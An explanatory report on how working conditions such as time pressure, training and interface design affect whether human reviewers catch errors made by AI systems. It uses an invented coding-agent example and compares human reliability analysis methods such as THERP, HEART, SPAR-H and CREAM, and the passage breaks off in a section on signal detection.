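# Operating conditions and the reliability of human-supervised AI systems

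## Supervised AI deployments and what makes their reliability vary

Many organisations let an AI system do a piece of work and make a person responsible for checking it. A radiologist rechecks scans that a detection tool has flagged, a lecturer reviews an automatic grader's marks, and a programmer approves code that a model wrote. The person's part is usually called human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor how a system runs and what it produces, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law call for it. They judge its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

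Human oversight can fail even when every reviewer is present. A reviewer may be new to the job, have only two minutes to check the output, or be using a screen that hides the most important line. These are examples of operating conditions, and they change how often errors get through even when the model stays the same.

### A coding agent and the people around it

Suppose a software company gives its developers a coding agent, which is a language model inside a scaffold. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools and instructions and runs its actions. A developer asks the agent to change the function that calculates customer refunds. The agent reads the code, proposes steps and writes the change, and the developer approves or refuses each step. A second engineer, the reviewer, then accepts or rejects the result before it reaches customers. Afterwards, a monitoring team checks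 the logs for faults that the developer and reviewer let through.

The company is invented, but its set-up is ordinary. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) models an internally deployed coding agent in much the same way. In its model, a developer specifies the task and oversees the session, the agent writes and runs the code, and the code must pass automated checks, AI review and human review before it reaches production. The system prompt, review requirements and alert thresholds shape how every other part of the process runs.

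In this arrangement the agent is the operator, the one that carries out the task. The developer, the reviewer and the monitoring team are supervisors, because each of them can approve, correct or stop its work. The company is the deployer: it put the system to use, and it decides how many reviews an engineer does in a day and which files the agent may touch. These are roles, so a developer who rewrites half the change by hand becomes the operator for that half. (EU law uses one of the words differently. In the list of AI Act terms published by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors.)

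The supervisors also work on different timescales. The developer and the reviewer do what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight, halting or changing single outputs before they do harm. The monitoring team mostly does systemic oversight, which covers many cases at once and fixes problems by retraining the model or redesigning the task. When the team checks the logs against regulations or contracts, it is doing what Gaube and colleagues call compliance oversight.

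### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of tasks a system gets right. Reliability is how consistently it gets them right across repeated runs and changing conditions. Two systems with the same accuracy can differ a good deal in reliability.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes a measure that distinguishes consistent agents from erratic ones, even when their average success rates are the same. They run each task several times, take the success rate p for that task, compute (2p − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time on ten tasks. One always solves the same eight and always fails the other two, so it scores 1. The other solves every task in four runs out of five, so it scores 0.36. A developer working with the consistent agent can learn which two tasks not to give it. The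 erratic agent's failures follow no such pattern, so the developer has to check every change it makes.

Rabanser and colleagues applied this and eleven other metrics to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. They used one benchmark of general assistant work (GAIA) and one of simulated customer service (τ-bench). Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but the overall reliability score rose only a little, with a moderate gain on the customer-service tasks and almost none on the general assistant tasks. Outcomes still varied between runs with the models' sampling randomness set to zero, where the provider allowed it. However, recent models' confidence estimates are much more accurate and they break fewer rules, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The evidence is narrow, with one scaffold per benchmark and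 only 26 customer-service tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that the choice of metrics is partly subjective.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) treat human oversight as part of the deployed system. They say a reliability claim is meaningful only if it defines failure, specifies a range of operating conditions, and rests on evidence gathered under those conditions. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure and the language model presents it as current. The technician accepts it and makes the wrong repair, although no single part of the system seems to have failed.

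Human supervisors also vary in reliability. A reviewer who catches a bad refund rule at ten in the morning may approve it at six on a Friday. The model's output varies with the wording of a request or tiny differences in computation, while the reviewer's judgment varies with tiredness or haste. A benchmark run measures only the model's variation. Rabanser and colleagues describe the human who reviews a coding assistant's output as a "reliability backstop", and suggest that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Whether it is acceptable as an assistant depends on how well the reviewer catches its failures that day.

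### The basic relation

A harmful error reaches customers when the model makes one and the supervisor lets it pass:

chance that a harmful error gets through = chance that the model errs × chance that the supervisor misses the error, given that the model has made it

The last factor is the miss rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent writes 1,000 changes and 50 of them (5%) contain a harmful fault. If the supervisor misses 20% of those, 10 get through, or 1% of all changes. Then the company halves the time for each review and moves the work to people who do not know the payments code, and the miss rate rises to 60%. Now 30 faulty changes get through, or 3%. The harm has tripled with the same model, and no benchmark of the model would show the increase. To get back to 1% by improving the model alone, the company would need one that makes harmful faults in only about 1.7% of its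 changes.

The miss rate is conditional on the model having made an error, so it depends on how well the reviewer catches the faults this particular agent produces. A reviewer who catches nearly every syntax error may still miss a refund rule that is cleanly written and wrong. The model's error rate and the reviewer's miss rate may therefore not be independent. Suppose a better model halves the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, but the miss rate doubles from 20% to 40% because the remaining faults are subtler and the reviewer has become less careful. The rate of undetected errors is still 1%, so the system is no safer.

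With two supervisors in a row, the relation gains another factor, the chance that the reviewer misses a fault the developer has already missed. The reviewer's ordinary miss rate underestimates this chance whenever the two checks share a blind spot, a risk Pan and colleagues warn about for agents built on the same model.

The relation also omits cases where a supervisor rejects a good change or "corrects" it into a bad one. Gaube and colleagues point to studies in which oversight introduced inaccuracy and bias. And it gives every harmful error the same weight, whether the error is a small overpayment or a leak of customer records.

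### Five working conditions

Much of what a deployer can change about the work falls under training, time, tools, interface and team coordination. Human reliability analysis is the engineering practice of estimating how often people fail at defined tasks. Its practitioners call such conditions performance shaping factors once an analyst has rated them for a calculation. Each condition can affect the agent as well as the people around it.

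| Condition | Example for the developer or reviewer | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The reviewer has never worked on payments and does not know that refunds exclude delivery charges. | The model's training data held almost no code in the company's in-house framework. |
| Time | Ten changes are waiting for review before a noon release. | A cap on the number of steps ends the session before the agent has run the tests. |
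| Tools | The reviewer cannot try the change out in a test environment. | The agent has no permission to read the database layout and guesses at it. |
| Interface | The screen shows the agent's summary and folds away the changed lines. | A tool returns its results with renamed fields or in a new date format. |
| Team coordination | The developer and the reviewer each assume that the other has checked the refund rule. | One agent hands the next a summary that omits a restriction. |

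The conditions in the two columns are parallel, but they don't work through the same mechanism. A deadline makes a person hurry, while a cap on steps cuts the agent off. The model's conditions also don't all matter equally. When Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random and changed the format of tool interfaces, most models handled it well. The models differed far more when the instruction was rephrased without changing its meaning, a sensitivity few managers would think to look for in a human colleague.

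### Automation bias and the difficulty of watching

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. In the example, the developer who has approved thirty-nine sensible steps shows this bias by approving the fortieth without reading it. So does the reviewer who reads the change and doubts the refund rule, but drops the doubt because the agent's explanation sounds confident.

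Some reliance on a coding agent is reasonable, because checking takes time and nobody would use an agent if they had to redo all its work. Reliance becomes a problem when developers' trust no longer matches where the agent makes mistakes, which is likely when the agent is mostly correct. At an error rate of 5%, a developer who approves everything unread is right nineteen times out of twenty. The remaining error may not surface for weeks and may never be traced to the developer, so the developer learns to keep approving work without reading it.

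Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which supervisors gather cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. A miss can begin in three ways. The cue may be absent, for example because the log didn't record which refund rule the agent applied. It may be present but go unnoticed in a long list of changed files. Or the supervisor may notice it but judge it harmless. Even a supervisor who reads the cue correctly still needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is feasible at that moment. Gaube and colleagues add that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can make monitoring worse by rewarding quick acceptance.

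In four workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of experts from psychology and computer science to check an AI grader's marks. The participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 student answers each, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with narrower strategies, such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the grader handled badly. Because the study was small and qualitative, it is good evidence of how the task feels but weak evidence of how many errors reviewers miss.

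Faas and colleagues draw on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, which claims that an effective overseer needs four things: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise the risk, control over their own conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. A bored or exhausted reviewer may have the necessary power and knowledge but still fall short on self-control and intention.

### What EU law requires

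Several of these conditions already appear in the EU's AI Act. The relevant articles apply only to high-risk systems, which include some used in areas such as biometrics and critical infrastructure, so writing code would not by itself bring a company's internal coding agent under them.

Article 14, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk systems to be built with suitable human-machine interface tools so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state. They must also be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the output.

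According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must monitor the system's operation and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months in most cases, and a monitoring team like the one in the example needs those logs to do its work.

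The two articles cover the five conditions unevenly. They name training and interface explicitly, and the power to override or stop the system falls under tools. On coordination, they require at least two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. They don't mention time explicitly. "Support" could be read to include it, but neither article sets a minimum review time that would rule out giving a trained and authorised reviewer fifteen seconds per case.

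Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act concentrates on providers, the companies that develop the systems, and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. This seems right for the running example, because the deployer sets the length of the reviewer's queue, and a warning about over-reliance does not shorten it.

As of October 2026, neither article applies. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. For AI built into regulated products, the rules apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

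### How researchers group the conditions

Gaube and colleagues, twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields, sort the conditions for effective oversight into human, technical and organisational factors. Human factors are the supervisors' knowledge, skills, motivation and behaviour, and training belongs in this group. Technical factors include the model's own reliability, means of detecting failures, and the supervisors' tools and interface. Organisational factors include available time, resources and a clear division of responsibilities, which covers team coordination.

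They then apply the grouping to both the task layer and the oversight layer. The task layer consists of the AI system, the people who work with it and the organisation of that work. The oversight layer has its own people, technology and organisation. For the software company, this means asking how long the developer has to work with the agent and how long the monitoring team has to review what happened. A deployer could give one of them plenty of time and the other too little.

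The framework includes a template for documenting all this, which was tried on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, writing down the roles exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the decision to the other. These trials tested whether the template was workable and helped people think, not whether it lowers the miss rate. The framework is also purely qualitative. A company with a miss rate of 60% could use it to list possible causes, but would still not know whether longer reviews or a clearer screen would reduce the rate more.

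## How human reliability analysis turns working conditions into error probabilities

Human reliability analysis quantifies how working conditions affect human error. The analyst starts with a nominal error rate, the chance that a person fails at a given type of task in ordinary circumstances, and raises or lowers it for each condition that makes the circumstances worse or better. The result is a human error probability. In the refund example, this would be an estimate of the reviewer's miss rate, and the calculation would show how much of it comes from the short review and how much from the screen.

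Engineers built most human reliability analysis methods for nuclear power stations, where a risk assessment has to combine the probability that a pump fails with the probability that the crew doesn't start the spare. Because they were designed for this setting, the methods work best when a trained crew does a defined task from a written procedure. A person who reviews an AI system's output may have no training, defined task or written procedure.

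### THERP and HEART

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) is the oldest method described here. Swain and Guttmann (1980) drafted it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The analyst splits a job into small steps and draws a tree in which each step branches into success or failure. The handbook's tables supply a probability for each branch, which the analyst adjusts for stress, skill and other performance shaping factors. The analyst estimates how likely each error is, then how likely it is that nobody detects or corrects it. The basic relation between a model's errors and a supervisor's misses has the same two parts.

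The final version of Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* is also meant to help its users recognise equipment, procedures and plant policies that make errors more likely. Its tables include people who check other people's work. For routine checks, the nominal probability of missing an error is 0.1 if the checker has written material to check against and 0.2 if not. The 20% miss rate in the refund example was invented, but it equals the handbook's figure for routine checks without written material.

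THERP takes a lot of work, since a single job can have dozens of branches. J. C. Williams proposed a quicker method in 1985, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART). The analyst picks one of nine generic task types, each with its own nominal rate, and then looks through a list of 38 error-producing conditions. Every condition has a maximum multiplier. The analyst judges what share of the full effect is present, from 0 to 1, and calculates:

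human error probability = nominal rate × [(m₁ − 1) × a₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1) × a₂ + 1] × …

Here m is a condition's maximum multiplier and a is the share of the condition that the analyst judges to be present. Suppose the analyst treats the refund review as a routine, highly practised task, with a nominal rate of 0.02. Time shortage has a maximum multiplier of 11, and at a share of 0.4 it multiplies the rate by 5. Distraction has a maximum of 4, and at a share of 0.5 it multiplies the rate by 2.5. The estimate is 0.02 × 5 × 2.5 = 0.25. But a second analyst might treat the same review as a complex task requiring a high level of comprehension, with a nominal rate of 0.16. The same two conditions then give 2.0, which the analyst has to cap at 1. Although the analysts agree about the conditions, their different choices of task type change the predicted share of missed faults from a quarter to all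 of them.

The multipliers come from published experiments, and Bell and Williams (2016) checked the multipliers in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*. Of some 25,000 papers, they kept 180 that had at least ten participants per condition, participants who resembled working people, and usable error counts. They excluded results that gave only reaction times. From the remaining papers they took the worst case the data seemed to support, using their own judgment to handle outliers.

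Some of the resulting multipliers bear directly on supervisors. Unfamiliarity with a task raises the error rate by up to about 17 times and time pressure by about 11, but boredom only by about 1.4. Bell and Williams raised the multiplier for displays and procedures with inconsistent meanings from 1.2 to 3, and added distraction, at up to 4, as a new condition. They also added time of day, with a factor of 2.4 between the best hour, around 16:00, and the worst, around 03:00. (By the clock alone, a reviewer at six on a Friday evening should still be doing fairly well.)

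The evidence behind these figures is uneven. Bell and Williams judged 32 of the 38 conditions fit for purpose, but for some of these they found no new evidence either way. Their multiplier of 1.2 for an unnecessary extra team member draws on two old studies and a newer one, in which learner drivers failed their test 1.29 times as often with another candidate in the car. Williams invented HEART, and his company paid for part of the review. They do acknowledge the gaps in the evidence, including the conflict between short-term and long-term goals, which nobody had studied systematically.

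### SPAR-H

The NRC wanted an even simpler method for routine use by its own analysts. SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis) needs only two nominal error rates and eight factors. Its manual, NUREG/CR-6883, appeared in 2005.

The analyst first decides whether the task is diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis means working out what is going on and what to do about it, and has a nominal error rate of 0.01. Action means carrying out a step, such as opening a valve, and has a nominal error rate of 0.001. If a task involves both, the analyst calculates an error probability for each part and adds them. For example, reading a code change to decide whether it is sound is diagnosis, and clicking the button that rejects it is action.

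Next the analyst rates each of the eight factors and reads off its multiplier. The values below are for a plant running at power.

| Factor | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Inadequate: certain failure; barely adequate: 10; nominal: 1; extra: 0.1; expansive: 0.01 | Inadequate: certain failure; just enough: 10; nominal: 1; at least 5 times the time required: 0.1; at least 50 times: 0.01 |
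| Stress | Extreme: 5; high: 2; nominal: 1 | Extreme: 5; high: 2; nominal: 1 |
| Complexity | High: 5; moderate: 2; nominal: 1; obvious diagnosis: 0.1 | High: 5; moderate: 2; nominal: 1 |
| Experience and training | Low: 10; nominal: 1; high: 0.5 | Low: 3; nominal: 1; high: 0.5 |
| Procedures | Not available: 50; incomplete: 20; poor: 5; nominal: 1; diagnostic or symptom-oriented: 0.5 | Not available: 50; incomplete: 20; poor: 5; nominal: 1 |
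| Ergonomics and interface | Missing or misleading: 50; poor: 10; nominal: 1; good: 0.5 | Missing or misleading: 50; poor: 10; nominal: 1; good: 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit: certain failure; degraded: 5; nominal: 1 | Unfit: certain failure; degraded: 5; nominal: 1 |
| Work processes | Poor: 2; nominal: 1; good: 0.8 | Poor: 5; nominal: 1; good: 0.5 |

The manual defines the levels for control rooms, and some definitions transfer badly to other work. "Barely adequate" time for diagnosis means about two-thirds of the time the diagnosis normally takes, which is easy enough to apply to a code review. But "extra" time must exceed both the normal time and thirty minutes, so the reduction in error probability for extra time can never apply to a ten-minute code review, even if the change needs far less than ten minutes. Team coordination has no separate factor and falls mostly under work processes,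 where poor practice only doubles the diagnosis error rate.

Consider a reviewer who has barely adequate time, less than six months' experience and a poor interface. Each of these has a multiplier of 10 for diagnosis, so their product P is 1,000. Multiplying the nominal rate N by P gives 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which is impossible as a probability. When three or more factors are negative, the analyst uses a correction:

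human error probability = N × P / (N × (P − 1) + 1)

For this reviewer that is 10 / (0.01 × 999 + 1) = 10 / 10.99, or about 0.91.

The formula applies the multipliers to the odds of failure, whereas the simple version applies them to the probability. A nominal rate of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 1,000 gives odds of 1,000 to 99, which is again a probability of 0.91. The probability stays below 1 however large the combined multiplier gets.

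Because the correction starts only at three negative factors, fixing one condition can raise the estimated miss rate. If the company fixes only the interface, two factors of 10 remain, the correction no longer applies, and the estimate rises from 0.91 to 1 (0.01 × 100), which means certain failure. An analyst can avoid this by applying the correction every time. The estimate then falls from 0.91 to 0.50 with the first repair, to 0.09 with the second and to 0.01 with the third. A company that stopped after the first repair might decide that working conditions hardly matter, although the same kind of repair would have cut the estimated miss rate by more than four-fifths if another condition had already been fixed.

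With a miss probability of 0.91, about 45 of 50 faulty changes would get through, compared with 10 at the original 20% miss rate. But under nominal conditions, SPAR-H gives a miss probability of only one in a hundred, while THERP's tables for routine checking give one in five or one in ten. The gap comes from treating the review as a diagnosis in one case and as a routine check in the other. The SPAR-H manual gives little guidance on this choice, because its worksheets start from a failure event that the analyst has already identified and described.

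Ratings can also overlap. A noon deadline leaves the reviewer short of time and under stress, so an analyst who rates time as barely adequate and stress as high multiplies the error rate by 20, even though both ratings may reflect the same cause.

The SPAR-H manual does not clearly explain where its multipliers came from. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* traces most of them to THERP. Because the two methods share much of their data, agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

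### CREAM

Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist who works on industrial safety, argued that context largely determines how people act, so he objected to treating conditions as adjustments to a fixed human error rate. His Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), published in 1998, starts from the working conditions and uses them to assess how much control a person has over the work.

The analyst rates nine "common performance conditions". Each rating counts as improving reliability, reducing it or having no significant effect.

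| Common performance condition | Counts as improved when | Counts as reduced when |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of organisation | Very efficient | Inefficient or deficient |
| Working conditions | Advantageous | Incompatible with the work |
| Interface and operational support | Supportive | Inappropriate |
| Procedures and plans | Appropriate | Inappropriate |
| Number of simultaneous goals | Never | More than the person can handle |
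| Available time | Adequate | Continuously inadequate |
| Time of day | Never | Night, with the body clock unadjusted |
| Training and experience | Adequate, with high experience | Inadequate |
| Crew collaboration | Very efficient | Deficient |

Two of the conditions can only reduce reliability, so at most seven can be rated as improving it, while all nine can be rated as reducing it. Hollnagel treated four of the conditions as depending on the others. If one of these four is rated as having no significant effect, but most of the conditions it depends on affect reliability in the same direction, the analyst changes its rating to match. This adjustment partly addresses the overlap between conditions, which SPAR-H leaves to the analyst.

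The two totals then mark a point on a chart that Hollnagel divided into four control modes:

| Control mode | How the person works | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Looks ahead and weighs wider goals | 0.000005 to 0.01 |
| Tactical | Follows a known rule or procedure | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Opportunistic | Reacts to whatever stands out, with little planning | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Scrambled | Acts almost at random, as in panic | 0.1 to 1 |

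In CREAM's chart, a person with seven improved conditions and no reduced ones is in strategic control, and a person with nine reduced conditions is in scrambled control. The hurried, untrained reviewer with the poor screen has three reduced conditions and no improved ones, which corresponds to opportunistic control. CREAM therefore gives a miss rate between 0.01 and 0.5, and SPAR-H's 0.91 is above that range.

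The wide ranges may accurately reflect how little anyone knows about the true rates, but they limit how a deployer can use the estimates. Fixing a working condition does not change the estimate if the reviewer stays in the same mode. The counting also gives every condition equal weight, so deficient training counts as much as a night shift.

For analysts who need a single number, CREAM's extended version assigns nominal probabilities to thirteen kinds of cognitive failure and adjusts them for the same nine conditions. Its nominal rate for a faulty diagnosis is 0.2, twenty times SPAR-H's rate for diagnosis. The two figures describe slightly different events, but a manager who saw only the label couldn't tell.

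When Hollnagel introduced the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) in 2004, he kept the nine conditions but did not use them to calculate error probabilities. He also added two conditions, the availability of resources and the quality of communication. The analyst rated all eleven for each function in the work, such as writing or reviewing a change, to judge how much that function's output would vary. Later versions of FRAM drop the fixed list and describe variability directly.

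### What IDHEAS-ECA changed

The NRC's newest method is the Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA), described in a manual of the same name by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022). The NRC developed it because analysts were applying human reliability analysis to situations outside the scope of the existing methods.

Instead of SPAR-H's two task types, the analyst considers five cognitive functions, each of which can fail separately: detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. This division is useful for reviewers because a reviewer who never scrolls down to the refund rule needs a different remedy from one who reads it and misunderstands it.

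The analyst calculates the chance of running out of time separately. This chance, Pₜ, is the probability that the task takes longer than the time the person has, with both times estimated as distributions. The analyst then estimates P꜀, the chance of a cognitive failure by someone who does have enough time. The combined probability of failure is 1 − (1 − Pₜ) × (1 − P꜀). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of changes need longer than the reviewer's slot and that the reviewer misreads 10% of the rest. The combined failure rate is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37, and it would still be 0.30 if the reviewer never misread anything.

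Conditions also combine differently than in SPAR-H. Familiarity with the situation, the quality of the information and the complexity of the task set a base rate. Each of the other conditions has a weight. The analyst adds up the amounts by which the weights exceed 1, adds 1 to the total, and multiplies the base rate by the result. Three weights of 10 would multiply the base rate by 1 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 28, whereas SPAR-H would multiply it by 1,000. At a base rate of 0.01, the estimate would be 0.28, which needs no correction to keep it below 1.

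In this example, the error probability differs by a factor of more than thirty depending on whether the effects of bad conditions are added or multiplied, and there is limited evidence on which is right. The NRC has collected human error data from the literature to support the method, including a table on the combined effects of several conditions. It has also commissioned PNNL, a US government laboratory, to evaluate the technical basis for how IDHEAS-ECA turns conditions into probabilities, which suggests that the NRC did not consider the question settled.

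### How well the predictions hold up

For decades researchers mostly compared one method's estimates with another's, which can show that methods disagree but not which is right. Boring, Forester and colleagues single out the International HRA Empirical Study because it compared predictions with what crews did. Fourteen crews worked through simulated accidents in HAMMLAB, a research control room in Norway, while teams of analysts predicted which actions would go wrong, how often and why. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* reports the results.

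*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports that the predictions were too low in one accident scenario and too high in another case. It puts the spread of the results at "close to three digits", which most likely means a factor approaching 1,000. It also reports that the depth of the analysis depended largely on the analyst's knowledge and experience, because the methods lacked clear guidance and analysts filled the gaps in their own ways.

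When a study includes only one analysis per method, it can't separate a weak method from a weak analyst. The US study that followed had several teams apply the same method to the same scenarios, which crews performed in an American plant's training simulator. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) compares teams that used the same method. The NRC describes significant agreement between the two studies' findings. Bell and Williams view the validation record more favorably, writing that HEART's quick assessments broadly correlate with known data and give insights equivalent to those from more complicated methods. Both views can be true, since estimates can correlate with real error rates and still be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

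Simulator tests are also limited by the small number of crews. If all fourteen crews get an action right, the true failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 19%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Such a study can show that analysts underestimated how difficult an action is, but it can't distinguish an error rate of 0.01 from 0.001, the range where many nominal rates lie.

Defenders of these error probabilities have traditionally argued that nobody should use them as exact rates. Swain and Guttmann wrote in 1980 that their probabilities should be adequate for judging the relative merits of different equipment, procedures and practices within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants". Bell and Williams similarly argue that the open questions about error-producing conditions concern how large their effects are, not whether they matter or which matters more.

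A deployer choosing between improvements needs only a ranking of their effects. In the basic relation, halving the miss rate does as much good as halving the model's error rate, whatever the starting values. But the methods don't always agree on the ranking. A company deciding whether to lengthen its reviews or redesign its screen would find that HEART gives time shortage a maximum multiplier of 11 and inconsistent displays a maximum of 3, which favors longer reviews. SPAR-H gives barely adequate time and a poor interface the same multiplier of 10, and gives a misleading interface 50. The ranking within HEART also depends on how the analyst describes the screen's fault, because a weak signal among too much noise has a multiplier of 10, almost as high as the one for time shortage.

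The deployer can't tell from a ranking whether the system is safe enough to run. That decision requires knowing the actual share of faults that get through, and the simulator studies give little reason to trust a worksheet's estimate of it.

### People who work with AI systems

Some recent attempts to connect human reliability analysis with AI use a language model as the analyst. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote accident scenarios for a leaking steam generator and then an IDHEAS-ECA analysis of them. Two experts in the method found the scenarios technically coherent, but they also found that the model had mixed up concepts from different methods and skipped parts of the task analysis that the manual requires. The trial is relevant to who might fill in the worksheets in future, but it provides no evidence about the error rate of a person who supervises a model.

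Work on new reactor designs is more relevant to human-supervised AI, because small modular reactors and microreactors will be much more automated than existing plants and their crews will spend more of their time watching. Studies of microreactors so far rely largely on qualitative categories, generic failure frequencies or simplified nominal rates. Good error probabilities for people who supervise automation are therefore scarce, even in the nuclear industry, which invented human reliability analysis.

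Data are even scarcer for people who check a model's output. THERP's data came from power plants, simulators, process industries, the military, laboratory tasks and expert opinion, and SPAR-H inherited much of it. The rate at which operators misread a dial is a poor guide to how often a reviewer will miss a refund rule that is cleanly written but wrong. A code reviewer also faces hundreds of small approvals, nearly all of them fine, whereas a crew in an accident faces one rare and obvious emergency. The older methods have no nominal error rate for the reviewer's task, and a new rate might not stay accurate, because the faults left to find can change with each release of the model.

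The multipliers have the same gap. Bell and Williams's entry requirements are a reasonable guide to filling it. They call for at least ten participants per condition, participants who resemble the people who do the job, and a count of errors. For oversight, researchers would also have to plant known faults in the model's output to count how many the supervisors missed. Qualitative work such as Faas and colleagues' grading workshops can help an analyst decide which conditions to rate, but it can't supply a multiplier without an error count.

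## How conditions and their effects are measured

To estimate a multiplier for time pressure on code reviewers, a researcher has to measure how little time the reviewers had and how many more faults they missed as a result. The researcher also has to know what the model was producing, because if it wrote subtler faults one month, the reviewers would seem to have been careless. The condition, the supervisor and the model therefore need separate measurements. The share of changes that reviewers approve is the easiest number for a deployer to get, but a change in any of the three can affect it.

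### Conditions and workload

Company records are enough to measure some conditions, such as how many months a reviewer has worked on payments or which files the agent could read. Workload is harder to measure, because a queue that one reviewer handles comfortably may overwhelm another.

The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, a person rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly they think they did. In the full version, the person also picks which scale mattered more in each of the fifteen possible pairs, and these choices set the weights for averaging the ratings. Many researchers skip the pairs and take a plain average.

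Different conditions can produce the same average. Suppose one reviewer rates a simple change before a noon deadline at 70, 5, 85, 60, 40 and 40, in the order just given. Another rates a difficult change on a quiet afternoon at 95, 5, 20, 85, 35 and 60. Both average 50, and only the time-pressure ratings of 85 and 20 show which reviewer was in a hurry.

A low score is also ambiguous, because a reviewer who has stopped reading the changes will probably find the work easy. People can also badly misjudge their own performance with AI, so a reviewer's feeling of control is weak evidence that they are catching faults. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) cites a trial of experienced developers by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The developers' estimates of how AI tools had affected their speed were off by about 40 percentage points.

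Situation-awareness probes test what a supervisor knows during the work. In the best-known version, the experimenter freezes a simulation, blanks the screen and asks what was happening, what it meant and what was about to happen. Gaube and colleagues list what oversight personnel need to be aware of, including the system's state, outputs and risks, the interventions available and their likely consequences. Experimenters could draw questions from this list. For the refund change, they might ask which files the agent has edited, whether the new rule covers delivery charges, and what the reviewer could still undo after approval.

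Freezing the task and hiding the screen to question reviewers interrupts their work, and the questions teach them what to watch for next time. This method also tests memory, but reviewers don't need to memorise a refund rule they can find on the screen in two seconds. Some researchers instead leave the screen visible and time the answers. With either method, a reviewer can answer every question correctly and still approve a bad change because the release is due.

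Logs record supervisors' activity without interrupting them, but attention has to be inferred. Queue length counts ten one-line fixes the same as ten rewrites. Seconds per approval is more useful when the number is small. Nobody reads 300 changed lines in four seconds, but a ten-minute approval may include a phone call. The delay between an alert and the supervisor's action combines the time to notice the alert, understand it and decide. The average delay also excludes the worst cases, which are the alerts that nobody acted on. If supervisors answered six out of ten alerts in 40 seconds each, the average is 40 seconds, even though they ignored the other four.

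Timing results also depend on how the analyst averages them. METR's trial covered 246 tasks by 16 developers, who could use early-2025 AI tools on some tasks and not on others. Lijo re-analysed the data and found that tasks took about 19% longer with AI by the geometric mean, which describes the typical task, and about 24% longer by total hours. Similarly, a company's typical review could get shorter while a few difficult changes increase total review hours.

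None of these records shows how a condition affects the miss rate. Reviewers work faster on easy changes, so short reviews may have few missed faults even if rushing causes reviewers to miss more. To isolate the effect of review time, the company would have to give reviewers the same set of changes, randomly assign some reviewers two minutes per change and others ten, and compare how many faults each group missed.

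### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

A reviewer may miss a faulty change because they couldn't tell it from a good one or because they had become more willing to approve. Signal detection theory separates these two causes, which a miss count alone combines. Each change gives the reviewer some impression that something is wrong, and this impression is stronger on average for faulty changes. A good change with odd formatting may still look more suspicious than a faulty one that reads smoothly. The reviewer rejects any change that looks suspicious enough, and the level of suspicion required is the decision threshold.

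A hit is a faulty change that the reviewer rejects, so the hit rate is 1 minus the miss rate. A false alarm is a good change that the reviewer rejects. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

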